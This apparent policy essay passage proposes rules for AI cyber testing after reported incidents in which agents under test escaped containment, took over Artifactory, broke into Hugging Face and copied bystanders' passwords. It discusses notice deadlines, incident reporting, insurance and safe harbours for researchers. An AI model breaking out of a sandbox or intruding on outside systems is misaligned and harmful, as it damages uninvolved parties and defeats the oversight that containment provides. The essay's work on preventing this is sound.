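The notice should give the owner enough information to act. Hugging Face had to begin reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models, according to the Darden article, and Luta Security says the guardrails on AI models blocked defenders during the response. A tester that holds the transcripts can tell the owner which accounts the agent used and what it copied. Irregular wants companies to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong. That is reasonable, since a transcript may contain other people's passwords,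 but the owner of a hacked server should not have to wait for that agreement.

A limit of 72 hours from discovery seems manageable for testers to warn bystanders affected by a test. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually give its maker longer to fix it before they publish. Khaleej Times reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will cut its default period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Even 30 days would be far too long for a bystander, because a company whose passwords an agent has copied needs to change them immediately.

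Giving notice takes the tester little effort, but the 72 hours begin only when the tester discovers a problem, so a tester that never reads its logs never has to give notice. OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly a day after noticing suspicious activity, which would have met the deadline even though the attack had ended a week earlier. The law therefore also needs a deadline for reviewing the logs, such as one week after each run.

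### Reporting near misses

Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting incidents. Existing state laws mostly apply only to catastrophes, so a new system would need a much lower threshold. It could require developers and testers to report whenever an agent reached a system outside its scope or took control of software meant to contain it, even if nobody was harmed.

It is uncertain whether a duty to report within 48 hours would have saved Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders learned on 5 July that agents had gained control of Artifactory. Under a 48-hour deadline, the report could have arrived on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations and four days before the attack began. A regulator with expert staff might have asked in time why OpenAI was still using Artifactory, but not if it read reports only once a month.

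The Irregular cases support this proposal less well, because nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened. Reporting would help most when one company's near miss can warn others. If any developer had spotted the open connection in January and reported it, Irregular's other customers could have checked their own.

Developers would bear most of the cost of reporting, and the government would have to pay people to read the reports. There might be a great many, since developers and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. A sensible rule would require immediate reports only when an agent had interacted with an outsider's system or broken out of its containment, and regular totals of all other incidents.

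Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, since a report is evidence of their own mistakes. American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. The arrangement excludes accidents and crimes, and injured passengers can still sue. AI testers could have similar terms.

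### Registering the people who check

Two Californian bills deal with the people who check AI systems. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also set standards for their conduct and let the public report misconduct. Auditors would pay to enrol, and would presumably charge their clients more.

The bill's registration requirement would probably not have applied to Irregular, which was testing for its customers, not auditing them under a state law. If it had, Irregular would surely have qualified, since four of the world's leading developers trusted it. Registration would also have been little evidence that its firewall worked.

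The register could still be useful after an incident, because a state agency could require testers to say which clients were affected in order to stay on it. Irregular declined to say this in August.

California's SB 813 is more ambitious and riskier. In its original form, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify that developers were managing their risks properly. A certified developer would then have had a defence against certain claims for injury or property damage. That protection might persuade developers to accept outside scrutiny. But the organisations would depend on developers for business, and a bystander could lose a claim because one of them had certified a developer too readily. A certificate is better used as evidence of reasonable care, which the bystander can challenge, than as a complete defence.

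### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. Examples are the six METR employees at Anthropic and the government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act.

Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny works. Anthropic found its January incident only while preparing material for METR. At OpenAI, an evaluator with access to every team might have connected the warnings from May and June. But to prevent the attack, the evaluator would also have needed the power to stop a test, or at least a contact who had that power.

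METR takes no payment from developers, so other funders pay its staff. Taxpayers would presumably pay for government evaluators. The main difficulty is finding enough skilled people, because developers want to hire them too.

Embedded evaluators may also start to see things as their hosts do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission always keeps inspectors at power plants but moves each one to another site after several years, partly for this reason. Evaluators' access would also have to extend to a developer's contractors, because an evaluator at Anthropic's offices would not normally see how Irregular had set up its machines.

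### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can compensate victims when a tester has little money of its own. It can also give the tester a reason to be careful, because the insurer can inspect the test environment and charge more if it finds an open connection.

At Anthropic's July rate and an assumed $2 million per affected run, the expected loss from 10,000 runs is about $850,000, and the premium would have to be higher to cover the insurer's costs. If a closed network reduced the rate to one in a million, the expected loss would be $20,000. A tester that could show its network was closed would therefore pay a much lower premium.

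Insurers have very few past losses on which to base their prices. One fault could also lead to several claims at once. Four developers used Irregular's environments, so an insurer that covered all four could have faced claims against each of them. Some insurers would respond by excluding the largest losses, which a small tester is least able to pay.

People who propose insurance as an alternative to lawsuits tend to miss that liability insurance pays only what the tester legally owes. If a court decides that a bystander's cost of cleaning up after an intrusion is purely economic loss, for which the tester is not liable, the insurer owes nothing either. Compulsory insurance therefore does little for bystanders unless the law also makes testers liable for that kind of loss.

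Nuclear power is again a useful comparison. Since 1957, American law has combined financial protection for victims with a limit on what plant operators must pay. Operators now have to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than their insurance covers. AI developers could support a similar fund, which would help small testers. But developers might well ask for a similar limit on what they must pay, and anyone who opposes exempting developers from liability should look closely at how high that limit is.

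It is also hard to decide who must buy the insurance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that mistakes by any company's agents can reach "complete strangers who never agreed to your risk decisions". Still, requiring every business with an AI assistant to buy insurance would be excessive. Cyber tests with reduced safeguards are a sensible place to start.

### Protecting independent researchers

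Independent researchers who test AI models without an invitation can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit for breaking a company's terms of service, even if they find something important. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers voluntarily promise not to sue or suspend people for clearly defined research that tests their models in good faith.

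In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists that year, Longpre and two colleagues complained that company rules barred outsiders from checking whether anyone could manipulate chatbots into threatening national security. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that there was still no major developer that offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI, the institute that published their work, notes that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

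The clearest progress since then came from HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems. In January it published a safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The organisation also promises to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work.

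CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that adopting the framework is voluntary. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said it was needed partly because the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The article also reports that OpenAI selects its own network of outside red-teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy covers people looking for security vulnerabilities, and the company asks them to coordinate with it before publishing. The leading developers therefore still have a good deal of control over who tests their models and how.

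It is hard to tell how many programmes have adopted the new safe harbour. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that, in May, 171 of 590 HackerOne programmes (29 per cent) had adopted the older version, which covers ordinary software. The count covers only the programmes that one researcher's account could see, and pwnkit has not published the data behind it.

### Who is asking for a liability exemption?

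While researchers were asking for protection, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that a few days later he called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

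Bessent was partly responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Uren describes such waivers as relief from antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The waiver would let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss slowing down together, but it would not excuse either of them if an agent broke into somebody's server, so Bessent was wrong to treat it as the same request.

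His complaint fits other proposals much better. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for extreme harms caused by AI. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill set "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection". Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill in 2025 that would protect developers from certain civil lawsuits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). Publishing a specification may be useful, but it doesn't help a bystander whose data an agent has deleted.

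Longpre proposes that developers give up their own power to sue or ban researchers. Suppose a researcher gets a chatbot to write attack code and reports this to the company. Under this safe harbour, the company could not sue her or close her account. If she then gave the code to an agent that broke into a dentist's records, the dentist could still sue her. Bessent could consistently accept this, because the person who caused the harm would still have to pay for it.

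A company can waive its own legal claims against a tester but not those of third parties, and existing policies already follow roughly this limit. GitHub tells researchers that it cannot authorise out-of-scope testing on behalf of third parties. HackerOne explains that adopting a safe harbour does not change which systems a researcher may test, and IBM excludes any testing that compromises or takes data.

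Developers may still object that criminals could pose as researchers to keep their accounts. This is a fair concern, and a reason to require researchers to identify themselves or report their work promptly. Small non-profit testers may say that protection from the developer is little comfort if one bystander's claim could bankrupt them. For them, the better answer is insurance or a shared fund. Companies that want a complete exemption would also be disappointed, since the rules are meant to deny them one.

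### A conditional safe harbour, applied to Irregular

Longpre's safe harbour would have made little difference to Irregular, which already had its customers' permission to test their models. A law could separately protect invited testers and developers if they work carefully. The EU's regulatory sandboxes already do something similar by protecting careful participants from fines, but not from having to pay compensation.

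A law could fine companies whose tests reach a bystander's systems but waive the fine on two conditions. First, before each run, an automated check must confirm that the agent's machine can reach only the listed addresses, and the tester must keep the result. Second, the logs must be reviewed within a week of the run, and anyone who discovers an intrusion must warn the bystander within 72 hours. The developer could not punish a tester for giving the warning, and bystanders would keep all their legal claims.

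The check would not slow testing much, because the runs happen side by side. If it took ten seconds, each run would start ten seconds later, and 5,000 runs would use about 14 more hours of machine time in total.

| Company | Was containment checked? | Were bystanders told in time? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | No working check stopped the runs | It says it made sure they were told, but gives no date | No |
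| Anthropic, first three incidents | No | It began telling them about three days after finding the intrusions, but missed the log deadline | No |
| Anthropic, January incident | No | No: it found the intrusion seven months later | No |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google, in Irregular's environments | None has reported a check | Their public accounts do not settle this | No, unless they can produce a valid check |

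The first condition decides almost every case, because a working check would have found the open connection and stopped the run. Irregular's usual check of fictional names would not count, since it doesn't cover the network. Anthropic might argue that it was entitled to rely on Irregular. The law could accept this if Anthropic had asked for the result of the check and Irregular had given it a false one. Only Irregular would then lose its protection, so every developer would have a reason to ask for the result.

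A tester would keep its protection if its check was sound, its agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, and the tester warned the victim the next day. It would still owe the victim whatever ordinary liability law required.

OpenAI could claim to fit that description in the Hugging Face case, even though it had restarted the tests with a product that agents had already taken over. The law should therefore suspend protection after any known escape until someone independent of the test team confirms that testing can safely resume.

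A single check at the start may not be enough for a long run. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI relied on a static assessment made when the test began, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. Testers should therefore repeat the check during the run and end the run if the result changes.

The safe harbour also gives testers that skipped the check no further reason to warn anybody, because they have already lost its protection. These testers may have the most to hide, and their victims may most need a warning. The law should therefore require notice separately from the safe harbour, with a larger fine for concealing an intrusion than for causing one by mistake. A tester that searches its old records and reports what it finds, as Anthropic did, should pay a reduced fine even if it never checked the connection.
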